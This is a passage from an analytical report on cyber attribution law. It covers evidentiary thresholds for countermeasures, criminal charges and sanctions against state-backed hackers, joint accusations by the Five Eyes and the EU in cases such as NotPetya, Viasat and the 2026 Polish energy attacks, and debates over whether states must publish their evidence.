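Even a graded scale assumes that a state acting alone must meet some standard of proof. The European team in Chen and colleagues' report says that international law sets no specific standard outside court. In that team's view, a state takes the legal risk of being wrong, and that risk restrains it. The Chinese team thinks a state should meet some evidentiary threshold before taking countermeasures or acting in self-defence, though it is unsure whether anyone can define the threshold clearly.

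Governments have not defined the required level of proof either. The Czech Republic refers to "a sufficient degree of certainty" and Germany to "a sufficient level of confidence". Estonia asks for reasonable rather than absolute certainty. These formulas exclude both guesses and a demand for perfect proof, but nearly every real case falls between those extremes. Some of the vagueness may be deliberate, since Eichensehr (2020) accused the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands of blocking the development of evidentiary standards for attribution.

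The European position probably describes existing law better, because the Chinese team cites no treaty or settled practice that sets a minimum standard of proof. But it restrains states only if their mistakes come to light. If Arden blames Belmark, keeps its evidence secret and never faces a judge, Belmark may be unable to show that the accusation was wrong. Under the Chinese team's threshold, Arden's own lawyers could at least check whether the evidence was sufficient before the government acted.

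### Evidence obtained unlawfully

Investigators sometimes get their best evidence by breaking into foreign networks. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 05*, a state suffers a series of cyber operations and asks the suspected state for help. When the suspect does not cooperate, the victim enters the suspect's networks without permission and discovers that military personnel took part in some of the operations.

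The ICJ dealt with a similar problem in the Corfu Channel case. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to collect evidence. The Court condemned the sweep as a violation of Albanian sovereignty but still relied on what the navy found. No general rule excludes unlawfully obtained evidence from the ICJ or other courts that hear disputes between states.

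The Chinese and European teams disagree about the use of illegally obtained evidence outside court. The Chinese team argues that, under the principle of good faith, a state should not base a public attribution on evidence it obtained illegally, and that a response based on such an attribution should not count as lawful. The European team argues that the victim's countermeasures can be lawful if the attribution is correct, but that the victim remains responsible for any law it broke while collecting the evidence.

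The Corfu Channel judgment gives the European team some support, although it concerned evidence before a court. The Chinese proposal would be hard to apply, because an accuser seldom reveals how it obtained its intelligence. The proposal would also protect a guilty state if the only proof was on its own computers, but it would discourage governments from hacking one another to investigate suspicions.

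The dispute also depends on which intrusions are unlawful. Most NATO allies probably think an intrusion with negligible effects does not breach sovereignty. On that view, Arden's investigators could copy files from Belmark's military network without breaching its sovereignty, and the Chinese team's objection would not apply. The objection would apply for a state that considers any unauthorised entry a breach.

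## The evidence that criminal charges and sanctions require

Arden can also act against the hackers themselves. Its prosecutors could charge the Lamplighters' commander, and its finance ministry could freeze the commander's bank account. Domestic law governs both steps, and a judge can enforce its evidentiary thresholds if someone brings the case to court.

### From probable cause to proof at trial

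American prosecutors usually bring serious federal charges through a grand jury, a panel of 16 to 23 citizens who hear the prosecutor's evidence in private. At least twelve of them must find probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the suspect committed the crime. The Supreme Court called this "not a high bar" in *Kaley v. United States* (2014). The accusation need not be more likely true than false. Grand jurors may rely on hearsay, and no defence lawyer takes part.

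Under the Justice Department's internal manual, which is stricter than the legal minimum, prosecutors should bring charges only if they expect to have enough admissible evidence for a conviction. Defendants can't enforce the manual in court, but it probably makes an indictment better evidence of guilt than the legal minimum alone would.

An indictment must state the essential facts of the crime, but prosecutors don't have to reveal how they know them. For a criminal complaint, a judge must find probable cause in a sworn statement, which is why the affidavit against Park Jin Hyok contained so much detail. How much evidence the public sees depends largely on which document prosecutors chose, so a sparse indictment doesn't mean the case is weak.

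At trial, prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt to a unanimous jury. The defence can cross-examine witnesses and have most hearsay excluded, and an intelligence agency may have to choose between exposing a source and withholding the evidence.

Few state-backed hackers face such a trial. Under *Crosby v. United States* (1993), a federal trial can't begin without the defendant, and Iran, Russia and China don't hand over their own hackers. *Justice Department Charges Four Iranian Nationals for Multi-Year Cyber Campaign* announced charges over a campaign against targets that included the Treasury and State Departments, but all four defendants were still at large. Prosecutors are more likely to get custody of a hacker who lives elsewhere. Canadian police arrested Karim Baratov, who had broken into email accounts for FSB officers, but he pleaded guilty in 2017, so no jury weighed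 the evidence. The FSB officers charged in the same case never appeared in court.

Even a conviction might prove little about a state's involvement. For computer fraud, prosecutors must prove that the defendant broke into a computer, but not who paid for the work. For economic espionage, they must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. But a theft can benefit a government that never ordered it, so this still wouldn't prove the instructions or control that Article 8 requires.

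### Three thresholds for sanctions

A sanctions decision begins with officials or ministers, and a court becomes involved only if the target sues.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Usually the Treasury Department | A government minister | The Council, made up of ministers from the member states |
| Threshold | "Reason to believe" that the person meets the criteria | "Reasonable grounds to suspect" that the person was involved | A "sufficiently solid factual basis" |
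| What a judge asks | Does substantial evidence support the decision? | Was the suspicion reasonable on the information available? | Does the evidence bear out at least one reason that would be enough by itself? |

The main American authority for cyber sanctions is Executive Order 13694, which President Obama signed in 2015. It lets the Treasury sanction people who it determines meet certain criteria, and courts have accepted that a reason to believe they do is enough. A judge must uphold the sanctions if they are supported by substantial evidence, which means evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate, even if the judge would have decided differently. In *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft* (2003), a federal appeals court allowed the Treasury to rely on hearsay and intelligence reports. The government may also show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the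 target.

The British test, in section 11 of the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, requires suspicion, which is weaker than belief. In a 1970 case about powers of arrest, Lord Devlin described suspicion as "a state of conjecture or surmise where proof is lacking". The grounds for it must still be reasonable, so a minister can't act on a hunch. A sanctioned person first asks the government to lift the measure and can then go to the High Court. If the evidence is secret, a security-cleared lawyer represents the person's interests in a closed hearing. In 2023 the court dismissed a challenge by Synesis, a Belarusian technology company, without requiring the minister to prove the allegation against it.

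The European standard comes from a terrorism case. The EU had frozen the funds of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a United Nations committee had listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2013), usually called Kadi II, confirmed that the freeze was invalid. Carter-Ruck's *Kadi II ECJ confirms annulment of Mr Kadi’s EU listing*, a law firm's account, explains that all but one of the allegations were detailed enough. The judges accepted even one worded as a possibility, because a listing may rest on suspicion. The freeze failed because the authorities had produced no information or evidence to support the allegations once Kadi challenged them, according to *Commission v. Kadi*, a journal note on the case.

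The EU's authorities have to substantiate their reasons for imposing sanctions, and the target doesn't have to prove innocence. The authorities may withhold secret information from the target on security grounds, but the court decides whether those grounds are good and how much weight to give evidence that the target can't answer.

Suppose each of these governments suspects the same programmer of writing the malware used at the port. Each has login records from an account in the programmer's name, which several colleagues may have used, and a report from a secret informant. This evidence would probably satisfy the British and American tests and could well persuade a grand jury. A trial jury that never heard from the informant should probably acquit. The European outcome is harder to predict because it would depend on how much of the informant's report the Council was willing to show the judges.

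European judges have used this power outside the cyber field. Euronews (2025) reported that they ruled for the Russian businessman Dmitry Pumpyanskiy, holding that "the mere fact" of having held executive posts a year earlier did not justify listing him for supporting the Russian government. Global Sanctions' *EU Court annuls Mikhail Gutseriev's February 2025 Belarus listing* (2026) describes a second win for another businessman. The Council had relisted Gutseriev after dropping three of its original grounds, including a claim that he had flown in Russian workers to replace striking state media staff, but the court annulled the new listing too. Both rulings suggest that an old job at a hacking company would be a weak reason to keep somebody on a cyber sanctions list.

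### The Mabna Institute case

In August 2026, American officials used both criminal charges and sanctions against the same group of Iranian hackers, six days apart.

The case began with an indictment of nine people in 2018. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Sealed Indictment* concerns the Mabna Institute, a Tehran company that prosecutors accused of breaking into universities worldwide. Its hackers allegedly wrote to professors in the name of colleagues at other universities, praising a recent article and linking to others. The links led to fake login pages that captured the professors' passwords. According to the indictment, the hackers compromised 7,998 accounts and stole 31.5 terabytes of material. Two websites then sold stolen articles, or access to the professors' library accounts, to customers in Iran.

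On 18 August 2026, prosecutors unsealed a replacement indictment with 17 defendants and 14 counts, according to *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2026). The eight new defendants include Behzad Mesri, whom prosecutors had already charged separately with hacking the television company HBO and demanding about $6 million in Bitcoin. Three others allegedly took part in attacks on companies and at least two government bodies that cost the victims more than $20 million to investigate and repair.

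On 24 August the Treasury sanctioned five men under Executive Order 13694. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day* accuses four of them over a hacking campaign against American critical infrastructure, and the fifth, Arman Kahzadian, over stolen digital assets. Defense One's *Treasury sanctions Iranian hackers tied to critical-infrastructure breaches* (2026) noted that four of the five were also defendants in the criminal case. The exception was Mohammad Reza Kadkhoda'i. Prosecutors may have lacked evidence against him that they could use in court, or they may have left him out for some other reason. The lower threshold for sanctions allows for either explanation.

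| | Indictment of 2018 | Charges of August 2026 | Sanctions of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Nine people | 17 people | Five people |
| Alleged state link | The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) commissioned the university hacking and funded parts of it. | The IRGC was behind many intrusions, and the company had other government clients. | The Ministry of Intelligence and Security directs the group. |
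| Support offered for that link | It says which defendant dealt with the IRGC, but not how prosecutors know. | The announcement cites none. | The announcement cites none. |

The 2026 announcements name different Iranian agencies, but they don't necessarily conflict. The university campaign ran from about 2013 until at least December 2017, while the Treasury describes work for the ministry since 2023, so the company, which hacks for hire, could have changed customers. The ministry could also be one of the "other Iranian government" clients that prosecutors mention.

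As with the GRU and the FSB in Poland, it makes little legal difference which agency was the customer. The hackers' own status is a harder issue. They appear to be contractors, so Iran would be responsible for an intrusion only if it had instructed, directed or controlled it. The Treasury writes that the group often hacks "on behalf, or for the benefit, of" the ministry, but benefit alone would not be enough. The Treasury also says that some members put their own profits first, and that two of them stole data from an Iranian telecommunications company in 2025. It is therefore unsafe to treat everything the group did as Iran's conduct.

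Neither the prosecutors nor the Treasury had to resolve this. The charges are conspiracy, computer fraud, wire fraud and identity theft, none of which requires proof of a government's role. In the main computer fraud counts, prosecutors allege private financial gain. Sanctions under the order depend on whether the activity came largely from outside the United States, what harm it did and whether it threatened American security or prosperity. The Treasury could therefore have sanctioned all five men without mentioning the intelligence ministry.

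The case against Kahzadian may not meet the last of those requirements. The only specific theft the Treasury describes is the takeover of a wallet holding just over $30,000 in Bitcoin, and it is hard to see how that alone could threaten the national security or financial stability of the United States. Officials may know of much larger thefts, but a court would need to find evidence of them in the record.

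The timing also calls for some caution, because the cyber sanctions were a small part of a wartime package against nearly 60 people, companies and ships. Starks (2026), in *Treasury sanctions alleged Iranian hackers as part of ‘economic D-Day’*, reports that the Treasury did not immediately say whether the men were connected to recent attacks on American water facilities. According to Defense One, the federal cyber security agency had not publicly blamed anyone for those attacks, although some officials suspected Iran.

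The defendants remain legally innocent, and the evidence against them will probably stay untested unless one of them travels to a country willing to extradite.

### No judgment on a cyber listing

The Kadi II standard applies to listings under the EU's cyber sanctions, but no court appears to have ruled on whether the evidence supports such a listing, or one under the British equivalent. At the start of 2025, a legal database listed no court case affecting the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2019/796* (2019), which created the EU's asset freezes for cyber-attacks.

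Most of the targets have little reason to sue. An intelligence officer in Moscow with no European bank account would gain almost nothing by winning, and would have to hire a European lawyer and answer awkward questions. A challenger must also act quickly. Lester (2026), in *EU General Court finds Moreau’s delisting application is out of time*, reports that the court dismissed a late challenge to a listing under the EU's sanctions on Russian hybrid threats.

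Companies with foreign customers have more to lose. In March 2026 the EU sanctioned two Chinese firms, an Iranian firm, and two founders of one of the Chinese firms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted restrictive measures against entities* (2026). The Council accuses one of the firms, Integrity Technology Group, of supplying products that hackers used to compromise more than 65,000 devices. If the company sued, the Council would have to show a link between those products and the hacked devices.

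Defending sanctions in court could be difficult if the evidence is secret. Poli and Sommario (2023), in *The Rationale and the Perils of Failing to Invoke State Responsibility*, explain that the Council of the EU relies on intelligence from member states. A government might rather lose a case in the EU courts than show the judges an intercepted message. Published forensic work, such as CERT Polska's reports, would be much easier to use.

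### Naming people without blaming their state

Charges and sanctions apply to people and organisations, so a government can use them without claiming that a state is legally responsible. Poli and Sommario quote a recital (an introductory explanatory paragraph) in the EU's 2019 decision, under which sanctions do "not amount to" attributing responsibility to a third state. Each member state decides for itself whether to make that attribution. The EU's cyber sanctions also cannot target foreign governments, although its sanctions over chemical weapons and human rights can.

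Poli and Sommario think member states wanted to keep the decision because it is politically sensitive and because some of them cannot check the evidence. A government with no cyber intelligence of its own might agree to freeze an officer's assets on an ally's word, but hesitate to accuse Russia of breaking international law.

The distinction between sanctioning individuals and holding their state legally responsible can look artificial. In 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers trying to break into the wireless network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The EU later sanctioned the officers without attributing legal responsibility to Russia. But they belonged to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, so their official acts were already attributable to Russia. The EU avoided accusing Russia and left open whether it had breached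 an international obligation.

An accuser must still name somebody, which is a problem when software chose the target. Nobody can put an AI agent on trial, and computer fraud generally requires a person who meant to gain access without permission. Under the EU's recitals, reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, sanctions should focus on attacks "wilfully carried out". The American order is a little broader, because it covers activities that "have the purpose of or involve" harm to critical infrastructure. It might reach a foreign company whose agent caused harm the company never wanted, if officials could show that the company was responsible for the agent's actions. Whether developers should be liable for such harm is a separate dispute.

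One American case shows the difficulty of sanctioning software directly. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the origin of cryptocurrency that North Korean hackers had used, partly under the cyber order. Part of the service was a set of blockchain programs that nobody could alter or switch off. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that these programs were not property, because nobody could own them, and so the Treasury could not block them. Most AI agents run on servers and model files that have owners, so the Treasury could freeze those assets if it identified the owner as a sanctioned foreign person.

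## Joint accusations by the Five Eyes and the European Union

Arden could also ask its allies to accuse Belmark alongside it. The Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have made several such accusations, and so has the European Union. Five governments sound more convincing than one, but some of them may have taken an ally's word instead of checking the evidence, and the public often can't tell which ones did.

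### From one government's finding to a common text

A joint accusation normally starts with one government's finding. That government often shows its allies only part of the evidence, because an intercepted message can reveal how spies obtained it. Each ally decides whether it agrees. Diplomats then settle the wording and a date, and everyone publishes within a day or so. Five Eyes governments have often issued separate texts, which can differ on details, while EU members have to agree on one.

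Governments differ in how much they check for themselves. In a position reproduced in the Cyber Law Toolkit, the Dutch government says it pays special attention to whether it has its own information or can reach an independent conclusion about what others have told it. Israel has noted that states with lesser capabilities have been able to rely on solid information from other states and from companies. Both approaches are reasonable, but an independent Dutch conclusion would be new evidence, while a signature that relies on an ally is mostly political support.

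It also matters who signs a joint accusation. Cyber agencies write technical advisories that tell network operators how intruders work and how to keep them out, and each participating agency adds its seal. Ministers and heads of government make political statements to tell another state that they hold it responsible. An advisory can also name a state, but an agency may add its seal mainly because it endorses the security advice.

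### Five governments on NotPetya

NotPetya, a destructive program disguised as ransomware, hit Ukraine in June 2017 and spread abroad, where it cost the Danish shipping company Maersk roughly $300 million. In February 2018 the Five Eyes and Denmark publicly blamed Russia, according to a weekly review by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR, 2018). Britain made the accusation first, and the United States followed the same day. The two had blamed North Korea for WannaCry in the same order (Axios, *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation*, 2018).

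The five governments' statements on NotPetya differed in whom they blamed and how they expressed certainty, although the governments seemed to agree. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* followed the same pattern as the British accusations of October 2018. The National Cyber Security Centre judged the Russian military "almost certainly responsible", with high confidence, and the government blamed the Kremlin. The White House blamed the Russian military without giving a likelihood or confidence level. The Australian Government (2018) blamed "Russian state sponsored actors", on advice from its own intelligence agencies and after consulting Washington and London.

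Canada's accusation was narrower. Its signals intelligence agency, CSE (2018), assessed that "actors in Russia" were responsible for developing NotPetya. That wording could describe a criminal gang as well as the state, and those who develop malware don't always release it themselves. New Zealand offered no assessment of its own. In *New Zealand joins international condemnation of NotPetya cyber-attack*, the head of its signals intelligence agency, GCSB, reported that international partners had attributed the attack to the Russian government, and supported their decision to do so. SecurityWeek's *U.S., Canada, Australia Attribute NotPetya Attack to Russia* inferred that New Zealand had relied solely on its partners' information.

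So only three of the five cited an assessment by their own agencies, and only two of those three blamed the Russian state. The White House presumably had American intelligence but didn't mention any.

None of the five disclosed much evidence. According to WiredGov's *Russian military ‘almost certainly’ responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack* (2018), the British cyber centre had seen "several indicators" of planning, research and technical skill. Those indicators would fit several countries' hackers. A Kremlin spokesman dismissed the accusations as part of a "Russophobic campaign lacking any evidence". American prosecutors gave much more detail in October 2020, when they charged six GRU officers over NotPetya and other attacks.

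### How the EU agrees on its words

The Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on malicious cyber activities* (2018), adopted that April, condemned the malicious use of technology, "including in Wannacry and NotPetya", but did not name Russia or any other state.

The EU handles such cases through its cyber diplomacy toolbox, a set of joint responses, created in 2017, ranging from private protests to sanctions. The Council of the European Union's *Revised Implementing Guidelines of the Cyber Diplomacy Toolbox* (2023) describe how it works. A member state or the EU's diplomatic service first raises an incident. A working party of national officials then hears briefings, mainly from the EU's own intelligence analysts. The analysts depend on contributions from national services, but member states "are not obliged to provide information or analysis". Any member state can propose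 a joint response. The officials discuss the options and whether to add an attribution, and the Council decides.

Under the guidelines, political attribution is "a sovereign political decision of Member States". The EU can coordinate 27 such decisions, but it can't make one for a government that disagrees. Council decisions on foreign policy normally require unanimity, and Table.Media's *EU holds Russia responsible for KA-SAT hack* (2022) noted that this applies to measures under the toolbox. One reluctant government can therefore block a joint accusation, though the others will probably try softer wording first. They can also respond without accusing anyone, because some of the measures don't require attribution.

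The guidelines list ten things to consider before a coordinated attribution, including EU unity, the risk of retaliation and the effect on diplomatic relations, but not the strength of the evidence. Investigators were presumably meant to assess the evidence earlier, and the guidelines do say that technical attribution contributes to the decision. Still, the list would do little to restrain a government that had weak evidence but strongly wanted unity. The EU's 2017 conclusions on the toolbox, which the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, had stricter wording and said that members should establish attribution in accordance with the law of state responsibility.

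Because 27 governments must accept every sentence, the EU has developed a ladder of wording, from weakest to strongest:

| What the EU does | Example |
|---|---|
| Condemns an attack and names nobody | NotPetya, April 2018: "firmly condemns the malicious use" of technology |
| Names the country the hackers worked from | Microsoft Exchange, July 2021: "from the territory of China" |
| Mentions an attribution but not who made it | Hybrid campaigns, July 2025: "malicious behaviour attributed to Russia" |
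| Names the state that carried out the attack | Viasat, May 2022: "conducted by the Russian Federation" |
| Names the part of the state responsible | Polish energy sites, July 2026: the FSB's 16th Centre |

In the 2021 example, Britain and the United States blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state for breaking into Microsoft's Exchange email servers. On the same day, the EU said only that the activity came from China and urged the Chinese authorities to act against it, without blaming the state. The wording in EEAS's *Hybrid threats / Russia* is unclear about whether the EU, a member state or somebody else made the attribution.

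NATO, which also works by consensus, tends to express solidarity with an accuser. In the *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2025), the allies "recognise" that Estonia, France, Britain and the United States had attributed cyber activity to the GRU. A year later, they only "take note" of the British and EU statements on Russia, according to the text in HSToday's *NATO’s North Atlantic Council Condems Russia’s Malicious Cyber Activities*. Both statements strongly condemn Russian cyber activity in general, but neither shows that each of NATO's 32 members had attributed the attacks.

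### Viasat

An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite network that the American company Viasat operates. Ukrainian authorities and businesses lost their connections, as did the maintenance systems for 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. According to Agence Europe's *EU condemns Russian attack on Ukrainian satellites on 24 February* (2022), this was the first cyberattack that the EU attributed to the Russian state. The EU had sanctioned a GRU unit over NotPetya in 2020, but its sanctions officially leave open whether a state is responsible.

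On 10 May the EU published a declaration on behalf of its 27 members, and the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia issued similar statements, as the Polish Foreign Ministry's *MFA statement condemning Russia for its cyberattacks against Ukraine* (2022) recorded. Germany also issued its own statement. Norway joined the EU's declaration a day later and reproduced it in the Norwegian Foreign Ministry's *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina* (2022). The EU condemned activity "conducted by the Russian Federation", and the British cyber centre called Russia's responsibility "almost certain".

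In a July 2022 declaration, which appears in the Norwegian government's *EU-erklæring om ondsinnede cyberhandlinger*, the EU deliberately used different words for different attacks. It recalled its "strong condemnation" of attacks on Ukraine that January and its "attribution" of the Viasat attack to Russia.

The best public technical evidence came from researchers at a company, SentinelLabs. They found AcidRain, a program that wipes routers and modems, according to Security Affairs' *EU condemns Russian cyber operations against Ukraine*. They judged with medium confidence that it resembled part of an older malware family that the American government had linked to Russia. That resemblance is modest evidence by itself. The timing was more persuasive, since it is hard to think of anyone but Russia who would want to cut Ukraine's communications an hour before the invasion.

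### Salt Typhoon and the value of a seal

In August 2025, more than 20 agencies from 13 countries (the Five Eyes, Japan and seven EU members) jointly issued an advisory about Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had broken into telecommunications companies and other networks around the world. The hackers' activity overlaps with that of a group the security industry calls Salt Typhoon.

The agencies named three Chinese companies and accused them of supplying cyber products and services to China's army and its Ministry of State Security. They published internet addresses, the software flaws the hackers had used, and detailed descriptions of how the hackers stayed inside a network. A telephone company could use this information to look for intruders, but very little of it helps an outsider check the link between the three companies and their alleged government customers, on which the attribution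 to China depends.

The Dutch intelligence services announced separately that they could confirm parts of the American findings with their own intelligence. An outsider can learn more from this than from an agency's seal on an advisory, because it means that a second government had its own evidence. The Dutch confirmation did not cover everything in the advisory, however.

### The accusations of 13 July 2026

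In July 2026, Britain and the EU jointly blamed the FSB's Centre 16 for the attack on Polish energy sites and imposed their first parallel cyber sanctions on Russia. *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting* (2026), an NSA advisory about the same centre, came out the same day under the seals of 19 agencies from 13 countries.

The UK government wrote that it was attributing the Polish attack "together with EU member states". The EEAS text uses the verb "expose" instead, though EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026) calls the result a "coordinated attribution". Neither the UK nor the EU gave a likelihood or a confidence level. France disclosed more about its own cases. Its Foreign Ministry listed intrusions at French institutions by year, in addition to the technical report on Turla.

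The announcements don't support the conclusion that the sanctions punished the people who attacked Poland. The EU listed nine people and four organisations, and Britain listed 24 people and organisations. Both described the intelligence officers among them as belonging to the GRU, not the FSB. The other targets included criminals, private companies and people connected with Rybar, a pro-Kremlin media outlet.

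The advisory describes how Centre 16 scans the internet for badly configured routers and copies their settings. It does not mention the Polish attack, so the agencies that put their seals on it did not thereby endorse the accusation over Poland. They did list Static Tundra among the security industry's names for this FSB activity, but warned that such names may not match their own groupings exactly. The listing supports CERT Polska's link from Static Tundra to the FSB, but not its link from the hacked Polish sites to Static Tundra.

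| | NotPetya (2018) | Viasat (2022) | Salt Typhoon (2025) | Polish energy sites (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | The Five Eyes and Denmark | The EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia | Agencies from 13 countries | Britain and the EU |
| Whom they blamed | "Actors in Russia" (Canada) or the Russian military (Britain and the United States) | Russia | Chinese state-sponsored hackers and three companies | The FSB's Centre 16 |
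| Stated certainty | "Almost certainly" (Britain) | "Almost certain" (Britain) | None | None |
| Public evidence | Very little | A company's malware analysis | Plenty on techniques, little on the link to the state | CERT Polska's earlier reports |

In the last two of the four cases, the accusers were more specific about who was responsible and no longer gave a likelihood. This makes the later accusations harder to compare with the earlier ones, and four cases are too few to establish a trend.

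### What extra signatures prove

Suppose a newspaper reader thinks there is an even chance that Belmark attacked the port. An allied intelligence agency then concludes that Belmark did it, and the agency is four times as likely to reach this conclusion if the accusation is true as if it is false. The reader's odds rise from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Each further independent assessment of the same quality multiplies the odds by four.

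| Independent assessments | Odds that Belmark did it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 4 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |

If five governments sign and four of them are repeating the fifth, the reader's confidence should stay at 80%. New Zealand didn't offer its own assessment of NotPetya, so the Five Eyes' statements would be worth between one and four independent assessments. On these invented figures, that puts the reader's confidence between 80% and 99.6%, and the published texts don't narrow the range much.

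Agencies that work separately can still make the same mistake if they all study the same malware. In this example, each agency would still name Belmark 80% of the time if it were guilty and 20% of the time if it were innocent, a ratio of four to one. If there is also a 5% chance that, with Belmark innocent, somebody has forged the malware well enough to fool all five agencies, then the probability that Belmark did it when all five name it drops from 99.9% to about 87%. More agencies studying the same malware could not remove that doubt, but an informant in Belmark's government might.

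Intelligence agencies have made this kind of error before. In 2003 the United States told the United Nations Security Council that several sources had described mobile biological weapons laboratories in Iraq. The claim depended mainly on one informant handled by German intelligence, code-named Curveball, who later admitted lying.

The signatories are also a selective sample of the allies approached. If Arden asked twelve allies to sign and five agreed, the public would hear only from those five. The other seven may have found the evidence weak or may have been protecting a trade deal, and they would rarely explain which.

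There are reasons to think that extra signatories make an accusation less likely to be careless, even when they add no new evidence. A government that sells a lot of gas or machinery to Belmark risks losing business by accusing it, so it has a reason to scrutinize the evidence first. More people also read the draft, and any of them may object, as the NSA did over Putin's motives in the 2016 assessment. These reasons justify giving a joint accusation some additional weight, but not four times as much.

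### Effects on behaviour and belief

Researchers have studied public attribution in general more than joint attribution, and the evidence that public attribution changes states' behaviour is mixed. The most encouraging figures come from FireEye, an American security company, which reported in 2016 that intrusions by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen by about 90% in two years. In that period American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and the United States and China agreed not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. But the decline began before the agreement, China was reorganising its army, and some hackers may have become harder to detect. The pressure also came mostly from one government, so the figures are little help in judging whether accusations work better when allies join them.

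Russia's record is less encouraging. Western governments accused it jointly over NotPetya in 2018 and Viasat in 2022, and NATO condemned it again in July 2025, five months before the attack on Poland. According to The Record, Putin was still calling European accusations baseless in June 2026. This makes a strong deterrent effect hard to believe in, though it doesn't prove that the accusations had no effect, because nobody knows how many attacks Russia would have carried out without them. The accusations may have been weak deterrents partly because the accusers seldom threatened much. CFR found that only the American statement on NotPetya promised consequences.

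The EU's guidelines require officials to monitor the effect of its responses. Outside researchers have begun by studying which toolbox measures EU institutions have applied, in *Right Thoughts Right Words Right Actions* (Sachs, Schmalfeldt and Zettl-Schabath, 2024) and its sequel, EuRepoC's *More Thoughts, More Words, Different Actions*. This groundwork is necessary, but even a complete record of EU statements would not show whether anyone in Moscow changed a plan because of them.

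Besides deterrence, the guidelines mention exposing an operation, helping potential victims protect themselves and preparing the way for other responses. An advisory can serve some of these purposes whatever the accused state does, because a company that reads it can fix its routers.

In *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), Jardine, Porter and Shandler asked 2,025 Americans to choose between responses to imaginary cyberattacks, and varied how certain the attribution was. People supported retaliation less when the attribution was less certain, and uncertainty made a bigger difference when the suspect was an ally than when it was a rival. If the same is true of joint statements, extra signatures may do little to persuade Americans who already distrust Russia, but more when the accused country is an ally. The experiment did not test this directly. A researcher could do so by showing people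 the same accusation with one, five or 27 governments behind it, and telling some of them how many of those governments had checked the evidence.

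## How much evidence governments publish, and whether they should have to

Britain broke no rule of international law when it blamed the FSB for the attack on Polish energy sites without publishing evidence. The United Nations encourages states to support their accusations, but several Western governments insist that publishing evidence is a policy choice. *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (Eichensehr, 2020) argues that publishing evidence should be a legal duty. Western governments have more reason to take that argument seriously now that China publishes accusations against the United States.

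### What the United Nations texts ask for

The 2015 UN report says that accusations of wrongful acts "should be substantiated", but this is only a recommendation, and the experts did not specify who should see the evidence. Arden could claim to have substantiated its accusation by giving a file to Belmark's ambassador, briefing its allies in private or posting the malware online.

The same report contains eleven voluntary norms of responsible behaviour. Under one of them, which Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm B* summarises as "consider all relevant information", governments should think carefully about an incident and its context. The General Assembly called on all member states to be guided by the report (Kastelic 2026, *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*). That gives the report political weight, but a government does not break the law merely by ignoring the norms.

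Western legal advisers soon said they saw no duty to publish evidence. In 2016, Brian Egan of the US State Department called releasing it a policy choice. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said in 2018 that a state did not have to disclose the information behind an attribution. France and the Netherlands later took the same view, as did Canada in 2022. In the UN working group that sat from 2021 to 2025, Australia and Denmark also denied a duty to share evidence publicly, according to Gronke and Steinbrecher. Germany said that a state needs sufficient confidence in its attributions and should substantiate them, which would still let a state show the evidence only in private.

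Russia and Iran told the same working group that nobody should hold a state responsible without technical evidence. In June 2023, however, Russia's FSB announced that the NSA had hacked thousands of iPhones in Russia with Apple's help, without offering proof that Apple had taken part.

China has been more sceptical about attribution. Eichensehr notes that Chinese officials have repeatedly called it nearly impossible when it suited them. In the working group, China argued that it might be premature to discuss countermeasures while states still disagreed about attribution and responsibility. That position is convenient for a country that others often accuse, but it is also logical, because a state can't lawfully take countermeasures unless its attribution is correct.

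In the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), member states reaffirmed the 2015 report, so its sentence about substantiation still stands, but they added nothing about attribution or evidence. They elaborated on five of the eleven norms, but not on norm B, and listed state responsibility only as a subject on which they had expressed views.

The permanent Global Mechanism that followed has two thematic groups, one on specific security challenges and one on helping states build capacity. Russia and Iran had wanted a separate group on international law. At the first full session in July 2026, Russia again pressed for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). The thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026. Global Partners Digital (2026) warned that progress could stall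 if members treat consensus as requiring unanimity. A duty to publish evidence would then need the agreement of governments that have denied for years that such a duty exists, so the Mechanism is unlikely to create one soon.

### Eichensehr's argument

Eichensehr accepts that existing law doesn't require published evidence, at least for operations below the level of an armed attack. Under her proposal, governments could still say nothing, but one that publicly accused another state would have to publish enough evidence for others to check the accusation, either by repeating the analysis or by combining the evidence with their own information. She suggests this would roughly amount to a verifiable version of "more likely than not". Unlike an ordinary standard of proof, her rule would also determine who gets to see the evidence.

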